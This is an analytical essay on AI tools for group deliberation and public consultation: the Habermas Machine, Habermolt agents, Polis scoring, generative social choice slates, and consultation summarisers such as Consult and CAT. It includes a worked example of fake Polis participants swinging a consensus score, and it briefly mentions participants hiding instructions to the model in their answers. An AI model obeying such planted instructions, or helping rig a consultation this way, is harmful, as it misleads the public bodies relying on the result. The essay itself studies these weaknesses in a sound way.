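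Some of Palomo Hernández's criticisms fit the machine better than others. Palomo Hernández calls the machine's idea of fairness utilitarian, but that describes the 2022 version, not the 2024 one, which uses rankings. A group statement can also avoid hiding a dispute by saying that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which Tessler and colleagues count as common ground. Palomo Hernández also objects that an AI model generated the questions and the researchers removed those they thought might provoke offensive comments. That filter shaped the experiments, but a group could bring its own question, as Palomo Hernández acknowledges.

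The objection about missing arguments is harder to answer. Participants reported moving closer to the group in 30.1% of rounds and not changing their views in 60.3%, but the experiments did not establish why some moved. A member might have found another person's reason convincing, which is the kind of change deliberative democrats have in mind, or might instead have gone along with a well-written paragraph that seemed to represent everyone's views.

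Tessler and colleagues accept in the 2026 paper that the machine may build less trust and empathy than a conversation would. They also see an advantage in privacy, because people may be franker when nobody is judging them. Which matters more probably depends on the purpose. Conversation may be necessary for neighbours who have to live with a decision, but not for a committee that needs an acceptable paragraph by a deadline.

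### Does endorsement favour bland statements?

A vague statement gives people less to object to, so maximising endorsement can favour vagueness. Tessler and colleagues found the machine's statements informative in small groups, but they warn that large groups might get "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

Low and colleagues have since tested this on Habermolt, the platform where AI agents deliberate for absent users. One of the team, Michiel Bakker, also helped to build the Habermas Machine. Habermolt's agents both write and rank the candidate statements, and the platform picks the winner using the Schulze method. In ten deliberations, the researchers compared ten ways of producing a statement from the same opinions. One language model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic acted as judges.

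For representativeness, each judge looked at a user's profile and opinion and decided whether the statement suited that user better than a plain AI summary did. For actionability, the judges scored each statement from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a fully drafted policy). The table shows four of the ten methods.

| Method | Preferred to the plain summary (OpenAI / Anthropic judge) | Actionability (OpenAI / Anthropic judge) |
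|---|---|---|
| Plain AI summary | 50% / 50% (by definition) | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| AI summary with an instruction to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Habermolt's rankings, Schulze method | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Habermolt's rankings, Bradley–Terry model | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both as representative and as actionable as possible. The Schulze statements were the most representative, but they mostly gave a general direction without details. The two judges' ratings differed on how specificity affects representativeness. The specific summary suited far fewer users than the plain one according to the OpenAI judge, but the Anthropic judge rated it better for most users and close to the Schulze statements. The researchers did not ask the users, so the size of the trade-off remains uncertain.

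The voting formula seems to matter much less than a short instruction to be specific. The Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each statement's strength from the same rankings, gave similar results to the Schulze method. Low and colleagues suggest making the winning statement more specific, but the group would then need to vote again, because people who endorse a principle may reject the policy that follows from it.

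### Visible predictions and discussion in layers

The 2026 paper proposes two changes that would meet some of these objections, though both still need testing. An earlier version, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025), dates from August 2025, so the paper was not a direct reply to Palomo Hernández.

The first is to show people the reward model's predictions and let them correct them during the discussion. In the example with three drafts, the fifth member would see the ranking A, B, C, change it to B, A, C, and B would win. The system could also send a member a question when its prediction of their preferences was uncertain. This would make the process more transparent, but it might also help people manipulate it. If the members who prefer A could see that B was about to win, they would have a reason to move B to the bottom of their rankings. The system could show each member only their own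 predicted ranking, but then nobody could check how it had represented everyone else.

The second proposal is to work in layers. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine these statements in groups of ten, and combine the ten results into one. A resident could easily check their table's statement against the opinions of the nine other people there, which is impossible with a single summary of a thousand people's opinions.

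But layers can also lose minority views. If each layer simply followed its majority, a view could prevail by winning six of the ten clusters, six of the ten tables in each of those clusters, and six of the ten people at each of those tables. Then 216 residents (6 × 6 × 6) could outweigh the other 784. This is the worst case, because the machine's statements can carry minority views upwards, but a view that the first layer leaves out has little chance of returning later. A single statement also cannot easily represent groups that want incompatible things, which is one reason to publish several.

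Zaghouani goes further and proposes letting participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them, and reconsidering the result if 20% of active participants object to it. The software would find out whose contribution a clause depends on by writing the statement again without that contribution. This design is also untested, but Bakker and colleagues did something similar in 2022, when they generated statements without some members' opinions and didn't tell those members. On a seven-point scale, the excluded members agreed with the statements 0.47 points less than the others did, though they rated the statements' quality about the same. The statements therefore reflected what particular members had written, and were not just agreeable to everyone.

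### When an AI representative takes part for you

Habermolt removes the need for people to take part. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Users decide how often their agent looks for new deliberations, and the agent joins one if it judges that it has enough notes on the user. It then writes an opinion, ranks the candidate statements and sometimes adds its own. Low and colleagues say that users need not know about most of the deliberations their agents join.

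The Habermas Machine uses predictions to choose which drafts people see, and people then vote on them. In Habermolt, an agent votes for its user, based on its prediction of what the user would want. When somebody adds a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of each agent's existing ranking until that agent updates the ranking. A user can therefore count as having a middling view of a statement that neither the user nor the agent has read.

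Someone who signs up has agreed to have a representative, but not to each opinion it submits. To address this, Habermolt lets users edit or withdraw anything their agent has done, and sends them a weekly email about the action that a language model considers most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents, only eight had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked, so we shouldn't treat their silence as approval, especially as opinions written from an agent's memory tended to sound alike.

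This low rate is also a bad sign for the proposal to let people correct the Habermas Machine's predictions, although people in a 15-minute session would probably pay more attention than people reading a weekly email.

Even when a user corrects the agent's memory, the correction affects only its future opinions. The user has to find and edit each of its past contributions to other deliberations, so correcting a more active agent takes more work. The platform also can't distinguish between a user fixing the agent's mistake and a user changing their mind.

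Elected representatives also act without asking voters about every decision, but they do so in public, where opponents and journalists can tell voters what they have done. A Habermolt user may have nobody to tell them what their agent has done. The platform could count only the opinions that users had approved, but it would lose much of the scale that makes delegation attractive. It would be easier to publish the number of approvals with each statement, so that 54 opinions with three approvals would not look like agreement among 54 people. The platform could also interview a random sample of users about topics on which their agents had already given opinions, and publish how often the users' answers matched their agents' opinions.

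None of this would replace what people learn by taking part. In the 2024 experiments, division fell among people who had read the group's statements and criticised them. An agent can read and rank statements for its user, but the user will not change their views without reading the result.

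## Polis and slates of statements: representing several groups at once

Polis, an open-source website for public consultations, identifies groups among its participants, then lists what each group believes and what they all accept, rather than choosing one statement for everybody. It finds common ground through a form of bridging, but it sorts people into separate groups, whereas Community Notes places them along a scale. A newer method, generative social choice, uses a language model to write a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict one another. It aims for proportional representation, which means the slate must reflect the shared views of any large enough group in proportion to the group's size.

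### How Polis finds groups

An organiser asks an open question, and participants answer with short statements. Polis shows them other people's statements one at a time, and they can agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply, which makes it harder to drag the conversation off topic.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), several of whom built the software, explain in *Polis* how it turns these votes into groups. It makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It fills each gap with the average vote on that statement and ignores people with fewer than seven votes. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the two patterns that account for the most variation in the votes, and places people on a flat map according to those patterns. It divides people into two to five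 groups based on their positions on the map, choosing the number that makes the groups most compact and distinct.

In 2015, a Taiwanese project called vTaiwan used Polis to ask how the government should treat Uber. After moderation and the seven-vote filter, 1,238 of nearly 2,000 participants remained. They formed two groups, one that favoured Uber and one that opposed it. The groups disagreed about whether taxi drivers had bad manners and whether Uber already had enough regulation. But both wanted drivers to carry liability insurance, and nearly everyone, including the taxi drivers, saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve taxi services. Small and colleagues argue that a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed this agreement.

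### A score that multiplies the groups' support

Polis ranks statements by a score called group-aware or group-informed consensus. For each group, the software calculates

(number who agree + 1)/(number of votes + 2)

and then multiplies the results for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 give a statement a neutral value of one half in any group that has not voted on it, and they stop one or two early votes from pushing that value close to 0 or 1.

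Suppose that 100 people form groups of 80 and 20, and that everyone votes on statements X and Y.

| Statement | Agree in the group of 80 | Agree in the group of 20 | Total agreement | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 76 | 4 | 80% | 77/82 × 5/22 = 0.21 |
| Y | 48 | 14 | 62% | 49/82 × 15/22 = 0.41 |

X is well ahead on total agreement, but Y scores nearly twice as high because most people in both groups accept it. As in the ten-rater example, multiplying gives the smaller group about as much say as the larger one. Small and colleagues say this helps protect minorities from the tyranny of the majority. But it only protects minorities that the software recognises as groups.

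### Where the software draws the groups

Suppose the software splits the group of 80 into two groups of 40. X has 38 supporters in each, while Y has 40 in one and 8 in the other. Multiplying across the three groups now gives X a score of 0.20 and Y a score of 0.14, so X wins although nobody has changed a vote.

The number of groups is often this uncertain in practice. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, collected data from 119 Polis conversations, each with at least 100 voters. For 112 of them, he recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, using Polis's own limits, and got a different number in 42 cases, usually a higher one. The numbers differ because Polis starts each update from the previous one, so the groups it reports depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff does not claim that his numbers are better. The number of groups still partly reflects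 how the software works, though organisers and journalists often present it as a finding about the public. The software also always looks for at least two groups, even in a population with no real division.

Outsiders cannot check the groups either. Polis's code is public and organisers often publish the votes. But the published data leave out the intermediate steps, and Gelauff could not reproduce the groups from them. In this respect, Polis is less transparent than Community Notes.

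### Which statements people see

Few Polis participants vote on every statement. In conversations where organisers let most new statements through, the median participant voted on 15% of those available. Polis chooses the next statement to show at random, with higher odds for statements that are new, that have attracted agreement and few passes, or that help to separate people on the map.

Gelauff calculates how strongly this lottery favours agreement. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported has an adjusted agreement rate of 11/12, and one that everyone opposed has a rate of 1/12. Polis squares the weights, so if the two are otherwise alike, it is 11² = 121 times as likely to show the popular one next. A statement whose first ten voters happen to oppose it may rarely be shown again. A bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026, and Gelauff suggests using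 conversations from that period to measure how much the weighting affects the results.

Missing votes can also change which statement wins. If nobody in the group of 20 had seen X, that group's factor would be one half, and X would score 77/82 × 1/2 = 0.47. X would then beat Y because its opponents never had the chance to vote against it. Organisers can guard against this by requiring a minimum number of votes from each group before calling a statement a consensus.

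### What moderators and fake participants can change

Organisers write the opening statements, a median of 23 in Gelauff's data, and decide which of the participants' statements to allow. They rejected about 45% of those submitted, although a few large conversations account for much of that total. Polis does not tell participants whether a moderator has accepted their statement.

In the Taiwanese consultation, moderators cut nearly 200 statements to 98, removing those that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. These are sensible reasons, but a moderator who wrongly rejected Y as a repeat of another statement would leave X with the higher score. Rejecting a statement also removes its votes from the map, which may move the boundaries between groups.

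Gelauff found some evidence that moderators mostly remove weak statements. He compared 1,212 rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes with others from the same conversations. The rejected statements drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement, mostly because more people passed on them, and the increase in disagreement was not statistically significant. We would expect this pattern if moderators were removing confusing statements instead of unpopular ones. The comparison does not cover statements that moderators rejected before anyone had voted on them.

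Faking participants may be easier on Polis than on Community Notes, because Polis is designed to put easy access ahead of identification. Somebody who clears their browser's cookies can count as a new participant. In the example with two groups, five fake participants would be enough to put X ahead of Y, with scores of 0.35 and 0.33. They would have to vote like the group of 20 on other statements, so that the software placed them in that group, then agree with X and disagree with Y.

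### A guarantee for groups that are large enough

The consensus score finds statements that every group can tolerate, but these may leave out what any group most wants to say, so Polis also lists statements that distinguish each group from everyone else. It can choose only from statements that somebody submitted, and its formulas do not give groups space in proportion to their size.

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) propose a method that addresses both problems. Participants describe their views in their own words, and a language model writes a slate of k statements, each expressing a complete position on the topic. The researchers want the slate to satisfy a condition they call balanced justified representation.

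The condition matches each person to one statement on the slate, with the same number of people for each statement. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people, so any 20 people who share a view have a claim to a statement of their own. The slate fails if 20 or more people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, but all rate their matched statements below that level.

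Formally, let n be the number of people and u_i(α) be how well statement α represents person i. A slate satisfies the condition if there is a matching ω, which assigns n/k people (rounded up or down) to each statement, such that no group S, statement α and level θ meet all three of these requirements:

- |S| ≥ n/k
- u_i(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S
- u_i(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S

Here α can be any statement on the topic, including ones nobody has written, so the guarantee is much stronger than one that covers only submitted statements.

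The equal matching makes the slate reflect how many people hold each opinion. If 80 people hold one opinion and 20 hold the opposite, a slate with one statement for each side would include everyone's view but make the sides look equally common. On a slate of five, balanced justified representation gives the larger group four statements and the smaller group one.

The condition doesn't guarantee every member of a group a good statement. A group of 20 has no complaint if just one member is matched to a good enough statement, because the third requirement then fails. In a group of 60 people who would all rate the same statement highly, up to 19 can still get something worse. A longer slate gives smaller groups a claim. Fifteen people in a hundred have no claim on a slate of five statements, but they do on a slate of seven, where the minimum group size is 100/7, or just over 14.

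### Building the slate

For 100 people and five statements, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the statement with the highest possible 20th-best rating among the people who remain. In other words, find the one that 20 people can all like as much as possible.
2. Match that statement to the 20 people who would rate it highest, and remove them.
3. Repeat until the slate has five statements and everyone has a match.

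Maximising the 20th-best rating is a compromise. Maximising the best rating could produce a statement that suits one person perfectly and nobody else, while maximising the worst would require a statement that all 100 people could accept, which might be very bland.

To see why the result satisfies the condition, suppose the algorithm ignored a group of 20 people who would all have rated some statement at least "excellent". When it removed the first of them, the whole group was still there, so it could have found a statement that 20 people would rate "excellent" or better. All 20 people matched to the statement it chose must therefore rate that statement at least "excellent". They include the first member of the group, which contradicts the assumption that the algorithm ignored the whole group.

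### What the guarantee assumes about the model

This proof assumes that the language model always finds the best possible statement and predicts everyone's ratings perfectly, which no model can do. Fish and colleagues tested the predictions on 100 people who had each rated five statements about abortion on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o predicted one of a person's ratings from their written views and their other four ratings, with an average error of 0.93 points. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

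Getting the model to find good statements was harder. GPT-4o was poor at picking out people who might agree with one another, so the researchers grouped people with a clustering algorithm and asked the model to write a statement for each cluster. They could not tell how close these statements came to the best possible ones.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also titled *Generative Social Choice*, work out how much such errors weaken the guarantee. They use a more thorough version of the algorithm, which tries several levels of support for each new statement. Suppose that no prediction is wrong by more than β points, and that every generated statement wins at least a fraction γ of the supporters that the best one would. The guarantee then covers a group only if it is at least 1/γ times as large as before and every member falls more than 2β points short of the level they could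 have shared. With β = 1 and γ = 0.8, a group would need 25 members instead of 20, and each would have to fall more than two points short. Other errors, such as misjudging a statement's length, weaken the guarantee further.

Even this weaker guarantee is hard to apply, because β is the largest error, not the average. With an average error of 0.93 points, some predictions could still be wrong by three or four. On a seven-point scale, a guarantee that allowed for errors of three points would rule out almost nothing. The theorem is still useful for designing a system, but evidence that a particular slate is representative has to come from the people it is supposed to represent.

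### Testing slates on people

Fish and colleagues collected that evidence in August 2024 for an updated version of their paper. They surveyed 100 US residents, whose mix of genders and past votes was similar to the country's, about abortion and generated five statements from the answers. Three supported abortion rights and one opposed abortion. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported making it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements.

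The researchers matched 20 people to each of the five statements to get the highest average rating. Of the 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". That is impressive for such short statements on such a divisive subject, although the researchers chose the matching after seeing the ratings.

A much simpler method did nearly as well. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the original answers and just asked it for five statements, 78 people gave their match one of the top two ratings. The researchers also looked for ignored groups by testing each slate against the statements on the other, which was the only test available. Both slates passed, since a violation would have needed a group of 20 people with a complaint, and the largest group had five members for the algorithm's slate and nine for the simple one.

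Boehmer and colleagues' version limits the total length of the slate instead of the number of statements. They tested it on three sets of drug reviews and on comments by 41 people from an earlier Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. In the Bowling Green test, people's matched statements scored an average of 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 2.54 to 3.06 for the four alternatives. But GPT-4o produced these scores, using a different prompt from the one that had helped to choose the statements. Both prompts were meant to measure the same people's preferences, yet their scores had a relatively low correlation, so at least one must measure them poorly. The abortion pilot is better evidence because real people rated the statements.

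Fish and colleagues recommend a further check before anyone uses a slate for an important decision. Participants would vote on one another's statements alongside the slate, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed an ignored group. This would let participants overrule the model. It would also offer some protection against people who hide instructions to the model in their answers, a problem the researchers consider unsolved.

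### Bowling Green's 25-year plan

Bowling Green also hosted a much larger Polis conversation in 2025. Warren County, which surrounds the city, has about 150,000 residents and is expected to have 233,000 by 2050. The county government worked with a local consultancy, Innovation Engine, and Google's technology incubator, Jigsaw. Their website asked anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county what they wanted to see there over the next 25 years, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*.

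In 33 days, people cast 1,034,868 votes on 3,940 ideas (WNKY's *What Could BG Be?*). With nearly 8,000 participants, that is about 130 votes each, so the average person voted on roughly 3% of the ideas. Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050* describes efforts to reach rural residents, immigrants and people from different economic backgrounds, but the organisers did not collect demographic information, so it is hard to tell who was missing or how well those efforts worked.

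Jigsaw's Sensemaker, a tool that uses Google's Gemini models, sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and summarised them in a public report. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI*, which promotes the company's own product, estimates that this saved 28 days of work and says that 83% of the residents surveyed expected the report to lead to a better plan.

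Doug Gorman, who leads the county government, was pleased by the level of consensus and cited riverfront redevelopment, which had over 80% positive feedback (Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*). Statement X also had 80% support, even though most of the smaller group opposed it. Officials would need to publish the level of support for the redevelopment within each group to show a consensus in Polis's sense.

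Eight groups of volunteers then combined the results with their own ideas, and Innovation Engine merged their recommendations into nine priorities. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which officials received on 30 April, includes the riverfront, a larger convention centre and more childcare. It mentions the million votes but gives no level of support for any of the nine priorities, so residents cannot tell from the plan which proposals the public favoured and which came from the volunteers.

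Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) reports that staff and Innovation Engine have since re-sorted the votes to match the headings of the county's official land-use plan, and identified points of agreement and disagreement. They are using this analysis to draft goals, and have scheduled public meetings and surveys on the drafts for August to December 2026. The new plan is due by the end of 2027. The consultation has therefore influenced what officials are discussing, but it is too early to say whether it will change what gets built.

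### One consensus statement or a slate

If a council has the votes on X and Y and needs a text it can adopt tomorrow, Y is the better choice, and a system like the Habermas Machine might improve the wording. But the council can't learn from Y why 16 of the 20 people in the smaller group would not support X, or what they would prefer. A proportional slate would give that group a statement of its own, which would help the council negotiate or compensate people who lose out.

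A slate also makes it harder to mistake a vague statement for real agreement. Fish and colleagues require each statement to express a whole viewpoint. They expect that if people's claims could be spread over several partial statements, the slate would fill up with inoffensive ones. Some evidence suggests that participants notice how statements are chosen. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat, with a nationally representative sample, in which people felt better represented by a summary from a social choice algorithm than by one from Polis.

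The disadvantage of a slate is that somebody still has to decide. Low and colleagues designed Habermolt to produce a single statement because they wanted a shared position that a group could act on, rather than a description of its disagreements. Officials who receive five conflicting statements can pick the one they already agreed with and truthfully say it came from the public. Publishing the whole slate, with the number of people each statement represents, would at least let residents see what the officials passed over.

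## Public consultations: language models that summarise thousands of comments

In Bowling Green, residents voted on one another's ideas, so the organisers had vote counts to work with. Most government consultations instead collect written comments, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them, which officials have to turn into something a minister or regulator can use. Language models now do some of the reading. Officials often need something other than a report of what most people said, although that is the obvious target for such a system.

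### Why counting comments is not enough

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets anyone submit "data, views, or arguments" on a rule that a federal agency proposes. Courts interpret the Act as requiring the agency to answer significant comments, and they have overturned rules that lacked a proper explanation. A comment can be significant because of its content, even if only one person sends it.

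Suppose an agency proposes requiring a new safety valve for home oxygen equipment. Twelve thousand people write that the valve costs too much, and one nurse writes that it freezes shut below −10°C and attaches maintenance records. The 12,000 comments all make the same argument, while the nurse's comment might show that the rule would kill people. A summary that gave each view space in proportion to its support, as a slate of statements does, would leave out the nurse's comment.

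*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US agencies over ten years and used language models to match them to particular provisions of the rules. The median provision that received any comments received only two, so a summary that ranked points by frequency would miss most of what people said about specific provisions. Agencies do use these comments. When the software matched a comment to a provision that the agency later added, the agency had adopted the comment's wording in 26% of cases.

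Commenters also differ in what they know about. Industry comments were mainly about costs (63%), law firms' comments about legal questions (67%) and unions' comments most often about safety (39%). A summary that dropped a small group could therefore lose a whole kind of concern.

The number of comments still has some value. Spangher and colleagues cite the legal scholar Nina Mendelson, who argues that agencies should take large volumes of individual comments seriously as expressions of democratic preference. But people choose whether to comment, so 12,000 objections don't show what the public thinks. For this reason, Britain's Department for Transport encourages its analysts to write "a dominant view was" instead of giving an exact percentage, according to its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025).

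### What each step can lose

A typical system removes duplicates, extracts claims, groups them into themes, counts the themes and writes a summary. The nurse's point could disappear at any stage.

| Step | What the software does | How the nurse's point could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Opening files | Converts attachments into text | The records are a scan that the software cannot read |
| Removing duplicates | Keeps one of each set of near-copies | The nurse added the point to a campaign's template |
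| Extracting claims | Reduces each comment to short statements | "Freezes below −10°C" becomes "may be unreliable" |
| Grouping | Puts similar claims under one theme | The claim joins complaints about noise under "quality" |
| Counting | Ranks themes by frequency | One mention in 12,001 comes last |
| Summarising | Describes the main themes | The summary stops before the last theme |

Many comments are lost when their files are opened and processed. Only about 71% of those that Spangher and colleagues collected were still usable afterwards, and the share ranged from 43% at one agency to over 95% at several others. The agencies' own systems may lose fewer.

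To find duplicates, Spangher and colleagues used MinHash, a method that estimates how many short runs of words two texts share. They then extracted claims from one representative comment in each cluster. Suppose the nurse pasted in a 300-word template and added 40 words about the valve. The template has 296 five-word runs, and the nurse's version has those plus 40 more, so the overlap is 296/336, or 88%. A filter that merged texts with an overlap above 80% would treat the comment as a copy. The 40 new words would be kept only if the software chose the nurse's version as the representative. It would be safer to also keep any text from the cluster's other comments that doesn't appear in the template.

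The Department for Transport built its tool, CAT, with the Alan Turing Institute, and designed it to look for rare points. A language model reads the responses several times in different random orders, and another step merges the themes it finds. The tool also lists "golden insights", points that only a few people raise but that may matter for policy. Officials check both lists while reading a random sample of responses, then the tool assigns the approved themes to every response by majority vote across several model runs.

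Reading a sample works well for common themes, but a sample of 200 from 12,001 responses has less than a 2% chance of including the nurse's. In pilots, the tool had already found 90% of the 749 golden insights in officials' final lists. We can infer little from that figure about insights that neither the tool nor the officials noticed.

### Minority opinions in summaries

For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers asked 300 Americans for their opinions on each of ten questions, and had 18 language models summarise the 3,000 answers. Another 4,500 participants each wrote an opinion, read a summary and rated it from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion and on three other qualities. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score each summary, from 0 to 1, against every opinion it was based on.

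The researchers then collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked the writers whether their views differed from most Americans'. For every model, people who said yes got lower scores for representativeness. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. A gap of 0.08 on the researchers' scale is roughly 0.6 of a point on the original five-point rating.

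The researchers also used software to pick out opinions that were unusual in content, such as one that tariffs would restart conversations about race. These opinions also scored lower, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The two minorities barely overlapped, partly because many people who felt their views were unusual had expressed common ones, often hesitantly. Randomly chosen groups showed a gap of only 0.001–0.002, so the difference does not come from comparing a small group with a large one.

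The evidence for the direction of the bias is convincing, but its size is uncertain. The scoring model's ratings correlated only about 0.48 with people's, although the figure for the best general-purpose language model was about 0.20. The scoring model may also be worse at detecting a rare opinion when a summary includes it, which would exaggerate the gap. Asking people with unusual views to rate the summaries would be a better test.

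A different model might not help much, because the best and worst of the 18 models tested were only 0.07 apart on overall quality. Summaries improved as the models read more opinions, up to about 100, and then stopped improving. This is a poor sign for anyone who wants a model to summarise thousands of comments.

### Speakers whom summaries leave out

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested five language models on 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates. The researchers had another model reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, then compared the result with the original speech. A speaker left out of the summary would therefore score close to zero, even if someone else had made the same argument.

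Speaking order made a large difference to how well the models represented each speaker. Two Claude models represented early speakers best, while Gemma 3 and Phi-4 represented the last speakers best and left out many in the middle. The effect was weakest in GPT-5. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention did not help.

Breaking the task into steps reduced the effect of speaking order in all five models. The models first summarised each speech separately under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. They then combined the entries under each heading before writing the final summary.

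The opinion study found no meaningful order effect, perhaps because its summaries did not have to name anyone. If a model skips one short opinion about tariffs, a later one will probably express the same view. But if it skips a nurse's comment that contains a unique fact, the summary loses that fact, much as a summary of a parliamentary debate loses a speaker the model skips. The order of comments could therefore matter more in rulemaking than the opinion study suggests.

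Working in steps did not remove the bias against less widely used languages. The models represented speakers of these languages less faithfully even when working from official English translations. Some of the loss may therefore have come from the translations, or from the software that compared texts across languages. The Claude models also covered left-of-centre parties more fully than other parties.

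### Combining opinions before writing

A model that writes a summary directly from conflicting comments also decides, without showing its working, which views to keep. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, separate the two jobs. They tested their method on film reviews. A language model first records each critic's opinions as pairs, such as "plot, positive", using seven fixed aspects. An algorithm then chooses the combined set of opinions ω that minimises

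D(ω) = f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ))

where K₁ to Kₙ are the critics' sets of opinions, d measures how much two sets disagree, and f combines the disagreements into one number. Only then does a language model write the summary.

The researchers compared this with a method that combines the reviews during writing. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on whether they covered the important opinions and whether they showed where critics disagreed.

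| Writing model | Coverage, combining while writing | Coverage, combining first | Disagreement, combining while writing | Disagreement, combining first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3B | 1.45 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| LLaMA-8B | 3.84 | 7.21 | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.09 | 7.03 | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.17 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 6.71 |

Combining opinions first improved coverage greatly for the LLaMA models but hardly at all for the Qwen models, so a government using a strong model should expect little improvement. The better reason to combine opinions first is that officials can inspect and correct the result before a model turns it into prose.

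The method would need changes for consultations. If f adds up the disagreements, the algorithm will choose the majority's view on each aspect. For example, if seven critics like a plot and three dislike it, "positive" has three disagreements and "negative" has seven, so the algorithm chooses "positive". A consultation tool should keep the numbers on both sides, with links to the comments. It would also need a place for claims that fit none of its headings, because nobody listing aspects of the oxygen rule would have thought to include frozen valves.

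### Models prefer procedural arguments

Spangher and colleagues also gave language models 558 proposed rules, asked how each should change, and compared the answers with real comments. GPT-5-mini argued very differently from people.

| Kind of claim | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Based on values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Based on personal experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |
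| Opposed to the proposal | 30.4% | 5.1% |

Asking a model to write as a union or another interested group changed its stance more than the substance of its arguments. Spangher and colleagues suspect that the formal language of a proposed rule leads models to write more like lawyers and agency staff.

This experiment tests comments that models generate, not summaries of comments that people wrote. Spangher and colleagues argue that a summariser with the same tendency would give an agency "what the median lawyer would have said", which the agency already knew. That worry is reasonable, but when the researchers gave GPT-5 evidence from comments on other rules, the share of its claims that matched a real commenter's rose from 18.1% to 24.7%. A summariser has the comments on the rule itself, which might help considerably more.

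An agency could find out by sorting the claims in a set of comments and in their summary into these categories, then comparing the percentages. If 6% of the public's claims came from personal experience and almost none of the summary's did, the summariser would have the same problem. The results already give agencies a direct reason to ask the public how it would react, rather than asking a model.

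### Consult, the UK government's tool

The British government runs around 600 consultations a year. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult, which finds themes in the responses to each question and assigns every response to one or more of them. Officials edit the list of themes before Consult assigns them, and can search the results on a dashboard. In May 2025, the government announced that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response. Officials would still review the themes and how Consult had sorted the responses.

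The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on disability benefits and employment support. Reviewers checked 87,738 answers to 17 questions.

| Comparison | Identical themes | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Consult and one reviewer | 73% | 0.816 |
| Two reviewers | 65% | 0.710 |

The F1 score falls when Consult misses a theme the reviewer chose or adds one the reviewer rejected. If the reviewer chooses A, B and C and Consult chooses A and B, they share two themes and make five choices in total, so the score is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8.

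The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult does this task at least as well as a human process. But the comparison favours Consult, because reviewers saw its answer first and changed it only if they disagreed. Suppose two reviewers each keep 73% of Consult's answers, and chance determines which ones. They will both keep an answer only 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73). Unless they often make identical changes, they will match each other less often than either matches Consult, even if Consult is mediocre.

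People may also accept a suggested answer that they would not have chosen themselves. The median review took 19 seconds. When the Department for Transport tested its own tool, the F1 score was 0.75 against themes that people had assigned independently and 0.93 against themes they had assigned by correcting the tool's answers. The two tests used different consultations, so people's acceptance of suggested answers may not be the only reason for the gap.

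Consult also sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry for £240 (MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025)). It agreed with at least one of two groups of experts 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison is also generous to Consult, which had two chances to match. Experts spent 22 hours checking the results, or less than two seconds per response, so they presumably checked only a sample.

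When reviewers of the benefits consultation changed Consult's answers, they usually added a theme it had missed, making 19,047 additions and 6,498 removals. The errors moved common themes by only half a place in the ranking on average, but the Incubator for AI excluded themes with less than 5% of responses from that test. The Incubator found no meaningful difference in accuracy between disabled and non-disabled respondents, an important comparison for a consultation on benefits.

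In the main round of checking, reviewers marked 4.5% of answers, or about 3,200, as making a substantive point that no theme covered. The Incubator for AI reasonably takes this as a sign that the list of themes had no major gaps, but these answers are also the most likely to contain something that officials had not thought of. Consult had no "none of the above" option, so without a reviewer such an answer would get an unsuitable theme or none at all. Adding that option and having officials read every answer assigned to it would be an easy improvement.

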